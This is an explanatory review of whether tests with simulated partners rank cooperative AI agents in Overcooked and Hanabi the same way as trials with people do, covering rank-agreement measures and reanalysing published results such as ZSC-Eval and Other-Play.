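# Whether tests with simulated partners rank coordinating AI agents the same way as trials with people

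## What are simulator-based evaluation and human trials, and what would agreement mean?

An AI agent that works alongside a person has to coordinate with them by sharing out the work and guessing what they will do next. Researchers measure how well an agent does this in two ways. In a human trial, people play or work with the agent, and the experimenters record how the team did and what the people thought of their partner. In simulator-based evaluation, a program called the simulated partner takes the person's place. The agent being evaluated is called the tested agent.

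Simulation requires far fewer resources than human trials. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, had 29 people complete sessions of at least 90 minutes to compare just two agents. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, recruited 114 people online, each of whom played 20 one-minute games. When all the players are programs, another hundred games require only computing time.

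A developer with a dozen candidate agents will usually test them all in simulation and then test a few with people. Strouse and colleagues used tests with unfamiliar agents as "a cheap proxy of performance with humans" and let the results guide which agents went into the human study. This is sound only if the agent that does best in simulation is also the one people do best with, or the one they like best (which may be a different agent). Otherwise, the best agent might never reach a human trial, and nobody would know it had been missed.

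Most of the evidence on whether it is comes from two cooperative games.

### Overcooked

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked for research. Two cooks share a small kitchen laid out on a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 timesteps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to the serving area. At every timestep, a player can move one square, stand still, or "interact" with whatever is in front of them. A typical game lasts 400 timesteps, about a minute. Each delivery earns the team 20 points, so a team that delivers eight soups scores 160. Some researchers count deliveries instead of points.

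The kitchen comes in five standard layouts, each awkward in its own way:

- Cramped Room is so small that the cooks keep bumping into each other.
- Asymmetric Advantages gives one cook a shorter way to the onions and the other a shorter way to the serving area.
- Coordination Ring is a loop, and the cooks must agree on how to travel round it.
- Forced Coordination splits the kitchen so that neither cook can make and serve a soup alone.
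- Counter Circuit rewards passing onions across a central counter over carrying them the long way round.

*Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2021) describes how a small habit can ruin a team. Its example is an agent that has only played with itself and uses one particular pot. When its human partner fills the other pot, the agent stands and waits for a soup that never comes.

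Researchers have since added kitchens with tomatoes and several recipes, but the original five remain in use. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) reports results for each of them. In *OvercookedV2*, however, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) found that agents fail with new partners in Overcooked largely because they land in situations they never saw in training, and much less because the partners follow clashing habits. They conclude that the game is a poor test of zero-shot coordination, which means working with a partner never met in training and without practice together. If they are right, an Overcooked ranking mostly reflects how well agents cope with unfamiliar situations. The ranking is still useful because people create many such situations, but it may not carry over to tasks where partners need shared conventions.

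### Hanabi

A shared code matters a great deal in Hanabi. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so they see their partner's hand but not their own. The team tries to build one stack per colour, from 1 up to 5. The 50-card deck has five colours, each with three 1s, two each of 2, 3 and 4, and one 5. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards.

On each turn a player plays a card, discards one, or gives a hint. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a number and points out every matching card in the partner's hand. Each hint uses one of eight hint tokens, and the team gets a token back by discarding a card or completing a stack. If a player plays a card that fits no stack, the team loses one of its three lives, which Siu and colleagues call bombs. The game ends when the stacks are complete, when the team loses its third life, or when each player has taken one more turn after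 the deck runs out.

The score is the number of cards on the stacks, from 0 to 25, but researchers differ on how to score a team that loses its third and last life. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) follows the published rules, which give that team 0. Much of the earlier research counted the cards played up to that point. A team that reaches 18 and then loses its last life therefore scores either 0 or 18, a difference large enough to move a risk-taking agent up or down a ranking.

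Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to spell out both the colour and the number of the 25 cards it needs. Players therefore read more into a hint than its literal content. If a partner points out one red card when other hints were available, that card is probably safe to play. A convention is a shared way of signalling that works only if both partners follow it. People reach some conventions by asking themselves why their partner chose a particular hint. Agents trained together can settle on arbitrary conventions. Carroll and colleagues mention a pair that used the hints "red" and "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, which a person would be unlikely to guess.

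### Kinds of simulated partner

The simplest simulated partner is a copy of the tested agent. The score from this pairing, called the self-play score, measures how well the agent plays with a partner that shares all its habits, which no person does.

An agent's cross-play score measures how well it does with agents that were trained or written separately. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a small game to show how far this score can differ from the self-play score. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers and earn money only if they choose the same one. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. Agents trained with themselves settle on one of the nine and score a perfect 1. Two such agents trained separately will probably have settled on different levers, and they average about 0.11. An agent that picks the 0.9 lever scores 0.9 with itself and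 with any other agent that reasons the same way. This agent ranks last in self-play and first in cross-play, even though both tests are simulations.

Hand-written partners follow rules that a programmer chose. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) scripted several Overcooked partners with deliberately lopsided habits. Some researchers also use partners that act at random to represent a very weak player.

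A human proxy is a program fitted to records of human play, usually by training it to copy what people did in each situation. It is the standard substitute for a person in Overcooked. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) also tests its agents with a humanlike bot. Some simulated partners fall between human proxies and trained agents. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) describes a model that learns from simulated players to generate many different partners and is then adjusted with a small amount of human data.

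A cognitive model starts from a theory of how people decide and has a few adjustable parameters, such as how often they make mistakes. Examples in these games are rare. The simulated human in *Optimal Behavior Prior* (2022) comes close to being one. *Optimal Behavior Prior* fits some of its parameters to human data and sets others by hand to make it behave like a person.

The newest kind of simulated partner is a language model. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) uses language models as partners in Hanabi and in smaller games. In other evaluations, a language model can play a user who asks an assistant for help.

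*ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares several of these kinds of partner. Human players are realistic and varied, but they are expensive and nobody can repeat the trial exactly. Human proxies cost less, but they need new data for each new task and don't vary much. Self-play agents are easy to produce, but they tend to resemble the partners that the tested agents trained with. Hand-written specialists avoid that problem but take a lot of labour to write. Only the paper's own partners, which are trained to pursue assorted preferences (discussed below), meet every criterion. The comparison is therefore partly an argument for the paper's toolkit, although the weaknesses it lists in the other kinds are real.

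### The agents

A handful of agents turn up again and again in these experiments. In Overcooked:

- Plain self-play (SP) learns only by playing with itself.
- Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), from Strouse and colleagues, first trains 32 self-play agents separately and saves early, half-trained and finished versions of each. The final agent then learns to do as well as it can with the whole collection.
- Maximum Entropy Population-based training (MEP), from Zhao and colleagues, works in a similar way, but rewards the practice partners for acting unpredictably and differently from one another, and gives the final agent more practice with the hard ones.
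- Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP), from Yu and colleagues, adds practice partners with private preferences, for instance one that will only handle tomatoes.
- Cooperative Open-ended Learning (COLE), which Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) present in *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, keeps adding new agents to its collection and trains each with an emphasis on the existing members that are hardest to work with.

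In Hanabi:

- SmartBot follows rules that the programmer Arthur O'Dwyer wrote by hand, and learns nothing.
- Other-Play, from Hu and colleagues, trains with itself while the program shuffles the names of the colours for each player. A private code such as "red means play your newest card" then stops working, and the agent has to find something sturdier.
- Off-Belief Learning trains an agent to interpret its partner's past moves as if a fixed, simple player had made them. In the basic version a hint then carries only its literal content, and no private code can form.

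Judging a simulated test requires knowing how the agents trained. Wang and colleagues object to testing agents with partners made by the same method as their practice partners, because that favours agents already used to such partners. But the partners in their own test pursue preferences over game events, and HSP's practice partners behave similarly, so HSP may have an advantage in that test.

### Team score and preference

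Yu and colleagues state the developer's aim as a formula. If *J(a, p)* is the average team score when agent *a* plays with partner *p*, then the team score with people is the average of *J(a, p)* over everyone who might use the agent. Nobody knows that whole population, so the developer averages over a set of simulated partners instead. If the layout, game length and scoring rule are the same, any difference between the two averages beyond chance comes from the partners.

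A preference rating is a person's stated judgement of the agent as a teammate. Experimenters collect it in several ways. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), players rated from 1 to 7, after every game, whether they and the AI had coordinated well. The 36 participants in *CooT* (2025) ranked agents that they could tell apart only by colour. Strouse and colleagues asked after every second game which of the last two partners the player preferred. Li and colleagues had 130 participants answer separate questions about the agent's intentions, its contribution and the teamwork, and then compare two agents directly. Answers to these questions can differ, since a player may find an agent easy to understand and still not want it as a partner.

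Careful trials hide which agent is which and vary the order in which people meet them. The order matters because people improve with practice. In Siu and colleagues' Hanabi trial, scores rose significantly from the first set of three games to the second, so an agent that always came second would have looked better than it was.

Recent trials tend to report both team scores and players' ratings. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) reports them separately, and the 40-person study in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) was designed to test both which method coordinates best and which one people rate higher. The two measures should be kept separate because they can give different results. Siu and colleagues found that Hanabi players clearly preferred SmartBot to Other-Play,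 although the team scores did not differ significantly.

### Level and order

"The simulation predicts the human result" can mean that the simulated scores are close to the scores people will get, or only that the agents rank in the same order in both tests. The invented figures below, for three agents and two simulators, show that either can be true without the other.

| Agent | Team score with people | Score in simulator X | Score in simulator Y | Preference rating (1–7) |
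|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 104 | 190 | 98 | 3.2 |
| B | 100 | 150 | 100 | 5.5 |
| C | 96 | 130 | 102 | 4.6 |

Simulator X ranks the agents in the same order as the human trials, even though its scores are 34 to 86 points too high. Simulator Y's scores are off by at most 6 points, but it reverses the order.

Whether imperfect simulated scores rank agents correctly depends on how large the errors are compared with the gaps between agents. If no simulated score is off by more than *e* points, two agents whose scores with people differ by more than 2*e* will be ranked in the right order, while closer pairs may swap. For simulator Y, the right order is guaranteed only for gaps above 12 points, and the largest gap in the table is 8. An error that is the same for every agent does not change the order, however large it is.

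A developer choosing among agents needs only the top of the order to be right, but deciding whether any of them is good enough to release requires knowing the level of their scores. A wrong order can also make little difference. If someone trusts simulator Y and picks agent C, each team loses 8 points a game, which is less than half a soup.

Published experiments often let us compare only rankings. Strouse and colleagues ran their simulated games for 540 timesteps and their human games for 300, so the raw delivery counts could not be expected to match. Wang and colleagues divide an agent's score with each simulated partner by the score of an agent trained specifically for that partner. This gives a fraction rather than a number of points, and they check it against results with people by comparing ranks.

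Simulator scores are in points and people's preferences are in ratings, so only the agents' rankings can be compared unless someone first works out how to convert points into ratings. In the table, agent A ranks first in simulator X and is also the agent people score best with, but people like it least. They like B most, and B ranks first in neither simulator.

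## How is agreement between two rankings measured?

Researchers have several measures of how well a simulated ranking matches a human one. A simulator can do well on one and badly on another because the measures penalise different mistakes. Which measure matters depends on how the ranking will be used.

### Comparing whole rankings

Spearman's rank correlation, usually written *ρ* or *r*ₛ, depends on how far each agent moves between the two rankings. If there are *n* agents, and *d* is the difference between an agent's two ranks, then

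*ρ* = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Identical rankings give 1, exactly opposite rankings give −1, and random rankings average 0. In the invented table at the end of the last section, simulator Y reverses the order of agents A, B and C. The rank differences are 2, 0 and −2, their squares add up to 8, and *ρ* is 1 − 48/24 = −1. (This formula assumes that no agents tie. If some do, researchers give them the average of the ranks they share and calculate an ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks.)

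Because the formula squares the differences, an agent that moves three places adds nine times as much to the sum as an agent that moves one. This suits someone who uses the whole ranking, for instance to decide which of a dozen training methods to pursue, because one method that lands far from its proper place could mislead them badly.

Kendall's tau, written *τ*, compares the agents two at a time. A pair is concordant if the same agent is ahead in both rankings and discordant if it isn't. With *C* concordant and *D* discordant pairs,

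*τ* = (*C* − *D*) / (*n*(*n* − 1)/2)

The bottom of the fraction is the total number of pairs. Dividing *C* alone by that total gives the share of pairs ordered alike, which is easier to read than *τ*. Without ties, *τ* is twice the share minus 1, so a *τ* of 0.40 means that 70% of the pairs are in the same order. The share suits a developer who wants to know whether people will do better with the old or the new version of an agent. It is the chance that the simulation gives the right answer for a pair drawn at random from the agents in the comparison, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

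Neither correlation gives extra weight to the top of the ranking. With five agents, swapping either the best two or the worst two gives a Spearman correlation of 0.90 and a tau of 0.80. But only swapping the best two would lead a developer who wants to release one agent to choose the wrong one.

### Counting the cost of a mistake

Selection loss measures what that developer cares about. Let *H(a)* be the average team score that people reach with agent *a*, and let *s* be the agent with the highest simulated score. Then

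selection loss = (highest *H(a)* of any agent) − *H(s)*

Simulator Y's selection loss is the 8 points a game that a team loses by playing with agent C instead of agent A. Simulator X's selection loss is 0. The same formula works with preference ratings in place of team scores, but it can give a different result. Agent A has a loss of 0 when measured by team score, but people rate it 3.2 and agent B 5.5, so its loss measured by preference is 2.3 points on the seven-point scale.

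When simulation is used only to choose a shortlist for a human trial, the relevant loss is how much worse people do with the best shortlisted agent than with the best agent overall. Adding agents to the shortlist can only reduce this loss, but it makes the human trial more expensive.

The drawback of selection loss is that it depends only on which agent the simulator ranks first. A useless simulator that ranks the best agent first by chance gets a perfect result, but might fail with the next set of candidates.

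Robotics researchers face a similar problem, since tests on real robots are slow too. In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) built SIMPLER, a set of simulated environments for testing programs that control robot arms. They compared simulated and real results over about 1,500 test episodes, and cared more about whether the programs ranked in the same order than whether their success rates matched.

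They criticized both of the usual measures. Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line, can be lower for a simulator that gets the order right but stretches some gaps more than others. It can also vary widely because of small chance differences when all the programs perform about equally well. Spearman's correlation doesn't depend on a straight-line fit, but it doesn't account for the size of the gaps either. A simulator that swaps two nearly equal programs gets the same value as one that swaps a good program with a much worse neighbour in the ranking.

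Their alternative is the mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV. For each pair of agents *i* and *j*, with real scores *R*ᵢ and *R*ⱼ,

violation(*i*, *j*) = |*R*ᵢ − *R*ⱼ| if the simulation reverses their order, and 0 otherwise

MMRV = the average, over all agents *i*, of the largest violation(*i*, *j*)

MMRV is the average, across agents, of the most serious mix-up involving each agent, so a lower value means better agreement. It runs from 0 to 1 for success rates and would be in points for Overcooked scores. With simulator Y, the worst mix-up for agents A and C is with each other (8 points), and the worst for B is 4 points, so the MMRV is (8 + 4 + 8)/3, or about 6.7 points. If people had instead scored 160, 100 and 40 with the three agents, the same reversal would give an MMRV of 100 points, while Spearman's correlation would still be −1.

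MMRV suits a developer who tests every change in the simulator and keeps whichever version scores higher. Some of those choices will be wrong, and the harm depends on how much worse the chosen version actually is.

Other robotics researchers have adopted MMRV. *AutoEval* (2025) uses it to compare how closely an automated procedure for testing real robots and SIMPLER's simulations each match tests run by people. *H2RBench* (2026) reports MMRV with Pearson's and Spearman's correlations.

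*H2RBench* calculates its Pearson correlation over combinations of method and task. This pooling gives more data points but can hide errors in how the methods rank. For example, two Overcooked agents might score 200 and 190 with people on an easy layout, and 60 and 50 on a hard one. Suppose a simulator instead gives them 190 and 200 on the easy layout, and 50 and 60 on the hard one. It ranks the agents in the wrong order on both layouts, but its Spearman correlation over the four results is still 0.60 because both agents score higher on the easy layout, as they do with people. *H2RBench* also reports MMRV for each task, which would reveal this kind of error. In Overcooked, it is safer to calculate agreement separately for each layout.

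### The ZSC-Eval human trial

Wang and colleagues did this when they compared their simulated test, ZSC-Eval, with results from people. They recruited 152 participants through a university platform and got valid data from 145, aged 18 to 35. Seventy of them had played the commercial Overcooked game. Each person played 14 games of 400 timesteps, one with each of seven agents on each of two layouts, Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. The layouts and agents came in random order, and players could tell their partners apart only by colour. After each game, they added that agent to a personal ranking. These rankings were generally consistent with the team scores.

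The published comparison covers five of the seven agents that Wang and colleagues trained: HSP, MEP, FCP, COLE and plain self-play. It omits TrajeDi, whose practice partners earn a reward for playing differently from one another, and E3T, which practises with a partner that mixes E3T's own moves with random ones.

Besides the human trial, the comparison includes three kinds of simulated partner: ZSC-Eval's own partners, human proxies, and agents trained by self-play. These are the ranks that Wang and colleagues give, with 1 as the best:

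| Layout | Partners | HSP | MEP | FCP | COLE | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | People | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| | ZSC-Eval | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| | Human proxies | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| | Trained self-play agents | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Counter Circuit | People | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| | ZSC-Eval | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| | Human proxies | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| | Trained self-play agents | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

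On Counter Circuit, HSP ranks first and MEP third with people. When human proxies replace people, the two agents swap places. Each moves two places and the others don't move, so the squared rank differences add up to 4 + 4 = 8. With five agents, *n*(*n*² − 1) is 120, and Spearman's correlation is 1 − (6 × 8)/120 = 0.60. With trained self-play partners, HSP drops from first to fourth and COLE rises from fourth to first, so the squared differences add up to 9 + 9 = 18 and the correlation is 1 − (6 × 18)/120 = 0.10. Both correlations match the published values.

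Kendall's tau compares the order of all ten pairs. The ranking from human proxies reverses the three pairs among HSP, FCP and MEP and keeps the other seven in the same order as the ranking from people, so tau is (7 − 3)/10 = 0.40. The ranking from trained self-play partners reverses five pairs, placing HSP behind FCP, MEP and COLE, and COLE ahead of FCP and MEP, so tau is (5 − 5)/10 = 0.

The Spearman values in the next table come from Wang and colleagues. The other columns are new calculations from their ranks.

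| Layout | Simulated partners | Spearman | Kendall's tau | Pairs ordered alike | Agent ranked first | That agent's rank with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | ZSC-Eval | 0.90 | 0.80 | 90% | MEP | 1 |
| | Human proxies | 0.90 | 0.80 | 90% | MEP | 1 |
| | Trained self-play agents | 0.70 | 0.60 | 80% | MEP | 1 |
| Counter Circuit | ZSC-Eval | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | HSP | 1 |
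| | Human proxies | 0.60 | 0.40 | 70% | MEP | 3 |
| | Trained self-play agents | 0.10 | 0.00 | 50% | COLE | 4 |

On Coordination Ring, a developer who wanted only the best agent would have found it with any of the three tests. The test with trained self-play partners has the lowest correlation with the human trials, but its errors are in the middle of the ranking and don't affect which agent comes first.

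The results differ in Counter Circuit, where HSP ranked first with people. A developer who relied on human proxies would have chosen MEP, which ranked third with people, and one who relied on trained self-play partners would have chosen COLE, which ranked fourth. Testing the human proxies' top three agents with people would have corrected the first mistake, because HSP was among them. HSP ranked fourth with the trained self-play partners, so a developer using that ranking would have had to test four of the five agents with people to include it.

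These losses are measured in rank places because the comparison includes human results only as ranks. Without average team scores for people, nobody can calculate the selection loss in points or the MMRV. The human ranks also have no error bars, although Wang and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals for their simulated scores. The missing scores and error bars matter most for the human proxies on Counter Circuit, which misorder only the top three agents. The published ranks are consistent with people scoring almost equally well with HSP, FCP and MEP, in which case choosing MEP does little harm and another trial might put it first. But people could also score two soups a game more with HSP, which would make choosing MEP a serious mistake.

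### How little five agents prove

Wang and colleagues conclude that ZSC-Eval comes closest to the human results, and their table supports this. However, its whole advantage over the human proxies comes from the order of three agents on one layout. On Coordination Ring, ZSC-Eval and the human proxies give identical rankings.

Five agents can be ranked in 120 different orders. If a simulator ranked them at random, one of those orders would match the human ranking exactly, for a Spearman correlation of 1.00, and four more would differ only by swapping two neighbours, for a correlation of 0.90. So 5 of the 120 orders, or about 4%, reach 0.90 or more, which is just under the usual 5% threshold in a one-sided test of whether agreement is better than chance. A correlation of 0.60 or more occurs in 21 of the 120, about one time in six.

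Recruiting more participants wouldn't lower the correlation needed to pass the threshold, because that depends on the number of agents, and there are only five. Having 145 people in the trial does make each agent's average score more precise, and so makes the human ranking more trustworthy. With seven agents, a correlation of about 0.71 would pass the same threshold, and with ten, about 0.56. Results for TrajeDi and E3T would therefore have made the comparison more informative, whatever they were.

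Two layouts provide more evidence than one, but less than two separate experiments would, because the same people played on both and the same training methods produced the agents. A method that makes agents good with unfamiliar partners on one layout will often do so on the other.

### The effect of a hopeless baseline

The chance calculation above still makes the simulated tests look better than they should. It treats all 120 orders as equally likely, but it was easy to guess that the self-play agent would come last. That agent comes last with people and with all three kinds of simulated partner on both layouts. In the wider simulated comparison that Wang and colleagues ran with seven agents, it came last in 81% of the rankings.

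Leaving it out changes the correlations a great deal. The other four agents keep their ranks, so the sum of squared differences stays the same, while *n*(*n*² − 1) falls from 120 to 60. Every correlation therefore ends up twice as far below 1. These are also new calculations from the published ranks:

| Layout | Simulated partners | Spearman, five agents | Spearman without self-play | Kendall's tau without self-play |
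|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | ZSC-Eval | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| | Human proxies | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| | Trained self-play agents | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Counter Circuit | ZSC-Eval | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | Human proxies | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| | Trained self-play agents | 0.10 | −0.80 | −0.67 |

On Counter Circuit, the human proxies' apparently moderate agreement with people nearly disappears. They order three of the remaining six pairs correctly, which is the average result of guessing at random. The trained self-play partners order only one of the six correctly, FCP and MEP, so a developer choosing among these four agents would have done better to reverse their ranking.

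Once both rankings put the self-play agent last, a random order of the other four gives a five-agent correlation of 0.50 on average. Even an exact reversal of the four gives 0. High values become much easier to reach by luck, as the following calculation shows:

| Spearman correlation with five agents | Chance if all five are in random order | Chance if self-play is last in both rankings |
|---|---|---|
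| 1.00 | 0.8% | 4.2% |
| 0.90 or more | 4.2% | 16.7% |
| 0.70 or more | 11.7% | 37.5% |
| 0.60 or more | 17.5% | 45.8% |

ZSC-Eval's perfect order on Counter Circuit still stands out, at 1 chance in 24. The 0.90 on Coordination Ring no longer does.

A very weak agent that both rankings put last raises the correlation between them, but this effect shrinks as the number of agents grows. If each ranking puts the other agents in an independent random order, the average Spearman correlation is 3/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the total number of agents. That is 0.50 for five agents, 0.27 for ten and 0.14 for twenty.

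A weak agent can distort Pearson's correlation even more, because Pearson's depends on how far behind that agent is. Simulator Y in the earlier invented table has a Pearson correlation of −1 with the human scores. Adding an agent that scores 20 both with people and in the simulator raises Pearson's correlation to 0.99 and Spearman's from −1 to 0.20, although the simulator still ranks the three serious candidates in reverse order.

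MMRV changes less. An agent that is last in both rankings has no violations, so adding it to four others lowers the average by a fifth. Selection loss doesn't change, because the weak agent doesn't rank first in simulation or with people.

A weak baseline is still useful for checking a new simulator, because a simulator that can't distinguish a bad agent from a decent one probably can't separate two decent ones. But a developer choosing among serious candidates should look at the correlation without the baseline, so a careful report would give the correlation both with and without it.

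Self-play is also a weak baseline in only some kitchens. Wang and colleagues found that it does well in simulation on Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages, where the training methods all score similarly. When scores are this close, small chance differences can decide the agents' order, and a rank correlation counts each of these differences as much as a gap of several soups.

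## Do scores with other trained agents predict scores with people?

An agent's self-play score says very little about how well people will do with it. Siu and colleagues collected published scores for two-player Hanabi agents. Four of those agents had also played with people:

| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play | With people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.1 | 22.5 | 15.8 |
| SAD+AUX | 24.0 | 21.1 | 9.2 |
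| Implicature AI | 18.9 | – | about 15 |
| Intentional AI | 12.6 | 13.8 | 15.0 |

SAD (Simplified Action Decoder) is a method of training Hanabi agents through self-play. SAD+AUX also learns to predict whether each of its own cards is playable or safe to discard. Other-Play here is SAD+AUX trained with the colour-shuffling described earlier. The last two agents follow hand-written rules based on the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of cooperative conversation.

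SAD+AUX scores 11.4 points more than Intentional AI in self-play and 7.3 points more in cross-play, though the cross-play comparison is weaker. With people, it scores 5.8 points less. Siu and colleagues warn that the papers behind these figures used different numbers of games and different pools of partners, and the human players differed too.

Other-Play and SAD+AUX are easier to compare, and Other-Play scores higher in all three columns of the table. Its lead in self-play is not meaningful, because the two tied when Hu and colleagues trained both kinds of agent themselves, with Other-Play averaging 24.06 and SAD+AUX 24.09. In the table, Other-Play leads by 1.4 points in cross-play but by 6.6 points with people.

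### Why the gap grew

Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each method, using four network designs and three random seeds (starting points for training). They then paired each agent with the others trained by the same method, and each pair played 10,000 games.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play, all 12 agents | Cross-play without the worst agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
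| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| SAD+AUX | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| SAD+AUX with Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

The four self-play scores are within 0.16 points of one another, while the cross-play scores differ by almost 20 points. The 1.4-point gap comes from the last column, and it is 4.4 points when all 12 agents are included.

The worst agent takes part in a sixth of the pairings, so its average score can be worked out from the two cross-play columns. The worst SAD+AUX agent averaged about 0.5 points with the other eleven, while the worst Other-Play agent averaged about 20. Evidently, all but one of the SAD+AUX agents had settled on compatible conventions. A person who plays with a SAD+AUX agent may be in the same position as that one agent.

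Agents can learn very strange conventions. In one pair of SAD agents, a hint of a particular colour meant "discard your first card" to the agent giving it and "play your second card" to the agent receiving it. Other-Play shuffles the colours during training, but this can't prevent a convention that treats every colour alike. Hu and colleagues found an Other-Play agent that used any colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". Two agents with that convention would do well together in cross-play, but both would baffle a person.

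A low cross-play score between agents trained the same way is a bad sign, because an agent that can't play well with such similar partners will probably not do better with unfamiliar ones. A high score shows only that the agents share conventions, which people might not guess. Hu and colleagues treat high cross-play scores as necessary for playing well with people, which makes the scores more useful for rejecting agents than for ranking the ones that pass.

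### The Other-Play human trial

The human scores for Other-Play and SAD+AUX come from 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but weren't experts. Each person played one game with each agent, and the order of the agents alternated between players. Hu and colleagues gave each deck to two different people, one playing with each agent, so that neither agent benefited from easier cards.

People averaged 15.75 points with Other-Play and 9.15 with SAD+AUX, with standard errors of 1.23 and 1.18. Other-Play did better on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on two and did worse on three. Siu and colleagues later wrote that the trial used only two deck seeds, which seems inconsistent with results for 20 decks. Treating the games as independent gives a rough 95% interval of 3.3 to 9.9 points for the gap. The trial is therefore good evidence that Other-Play is better with people, though it gives only an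 imprecise estimate of the difference.

Hu and colleagues let teams keep their points after losing their third life, which happened in 45% of games with Other-Play and 85% with SAD+AUX. Under the published rules, those teams would score 0, but Other-Play would still rank above SAD+AUX. Only three SAD+AUX teams survived, and each could score at most 25 points, so the average over 20 games could be at most 3.75. The Other-Play teams scored 315 points in all, and the nine that lost their third life contributed at most 24 each. The survivors therefore scored at least 99 points, which gives an average of at least 4.95 over 20 games.

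The growth of the gap from 1.4 to 6.6 points is less certain than the order, because the two figures don't describe the same agents. The cross-play scores are averages over groups of agents. People played with the Other-Play agent that had the best cross-play results in its group, and with a SAD+AUX agent that Hu and colleagues had downloaded from an earlier project. The downloaded agent scored 20.99 in cross-play, but its partners differed from it only in their random seed.

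Siu and colleagues also expected Other-Play's training to give it an advantage over the rule-based SmartBot. Other-Play scored 1.1 points higher in self-play and had the best published cross-play score of any Hanabi agent. But in their trial with people, team scores with the two agents did not differ significantly (p = 0.71).

Cross-play isn't necessarily a harder test when the agents' training code differs as well as their random seed. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, asked whether agents trained with Other-Play would still coordinate if different teams had written the training code. They imitated this by changing details such as the learning-rate schedule and the number of network layers, and tested the agents in Yokai, another cooperative game. Of 22 versions of the code, they dropped 11 whose agents did badly in self-play. Agents from the same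 version averaged 4.89 points together, and agents from different versions averaged 4.85. This supports the usual shortcut of changing only the random seed, at least for one method in one game. No people took part, so the study doesn't show whether either kind of cross-play predicts scores with people.

### Fictitious Co-Play and less similar partners

Strouse and colleagues tested their Overcooked agents with a wider range of partners. FCP trains with partners that have stopped learning, so it has to adapt to them. It learns a best response, the way of playing that earns the highest team score with those partners. The partners' different random seeds give them different habits, such as which way they step to get past another cook. Their less trained versions stand in for less skilled players.

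The trial compared FCP with three other agents:

- Plain self-play (SP).
- Population play (PP), in which 32 agents learn together in random pairs.
- Behavioural cloning play (BCP), which learns with a model trained to copy human play (behaviour cloning).

Strouse and colleagues recorded five games between people on each of the five layouts and divided the data in half. They used one half to build BCP's practice partner and the other to build a human proxy for testing. They also tested the agents with unfamiliar self-play agents of varying skill and with untrained agents. Each tested agent played 10 games with every partner, and they repeated the procedure for five training seeds.

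FCP delivered significantly more soups than the other three agents with every kind of partner. BCP also did significantly better than self-play. Carroll and colleagues had found that agents trained without human data did very well when paired with themselves but drastically worse with a human proxy.

FCP also did best in the human trial, in which each of the 114 participants played with agents from every training method, in random order. Averaged over the layouts, FCP scored significantly higher than each of the other methods (p < 0.001), and it did at least as well as they did on every individual layout. BCP again beat self-play. BCP and PP did not differ significantly, so the trial gives no clear order for those two that a simulated test could match.

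Two of the three simulated tests were easier for FCP than they look. Its practice partners included untrained agents, so its success with untrained partners may not be surprising, as Strouse and colleagues acknowledge. The unfamiliar self-play agents were trained in almost the same way as the rest of its practice partners. The human proxy is a better test because any advantage from similar training should have gone to BCP, yet FCP still scored higher.

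They also tested variants of FCP to find out which part of its training mattered. These are the average deliveries in a game of 540 timesteps:

| Variant | Human proxy | Varied self-play agents | Untrained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCP | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| FCP, varied network designs | 9.9 | 11.1 | 8.4 |
| FCP, finished partners only, varied network designs | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |
| FCP, finished partners only | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |

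The variants rank in the same order with all three kinds of partner, but the gaps between them differ in size. FCP makes 1.6 times as many deliveries as the lowest-ranked variant with self-play partners, 2.3 times as many with the human proxy and 8.6 times as many with untrained agents. A developer deciding whether the extra practice partners are worth the effort would get a different answer with each kind of test partner.

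People played with only the top and bottom variants, and FCP again did better (p < 0.001). The version with varied network designs scored very close to FCP in simulation but wasn't tested with people, so it may do just as well with them, or better.

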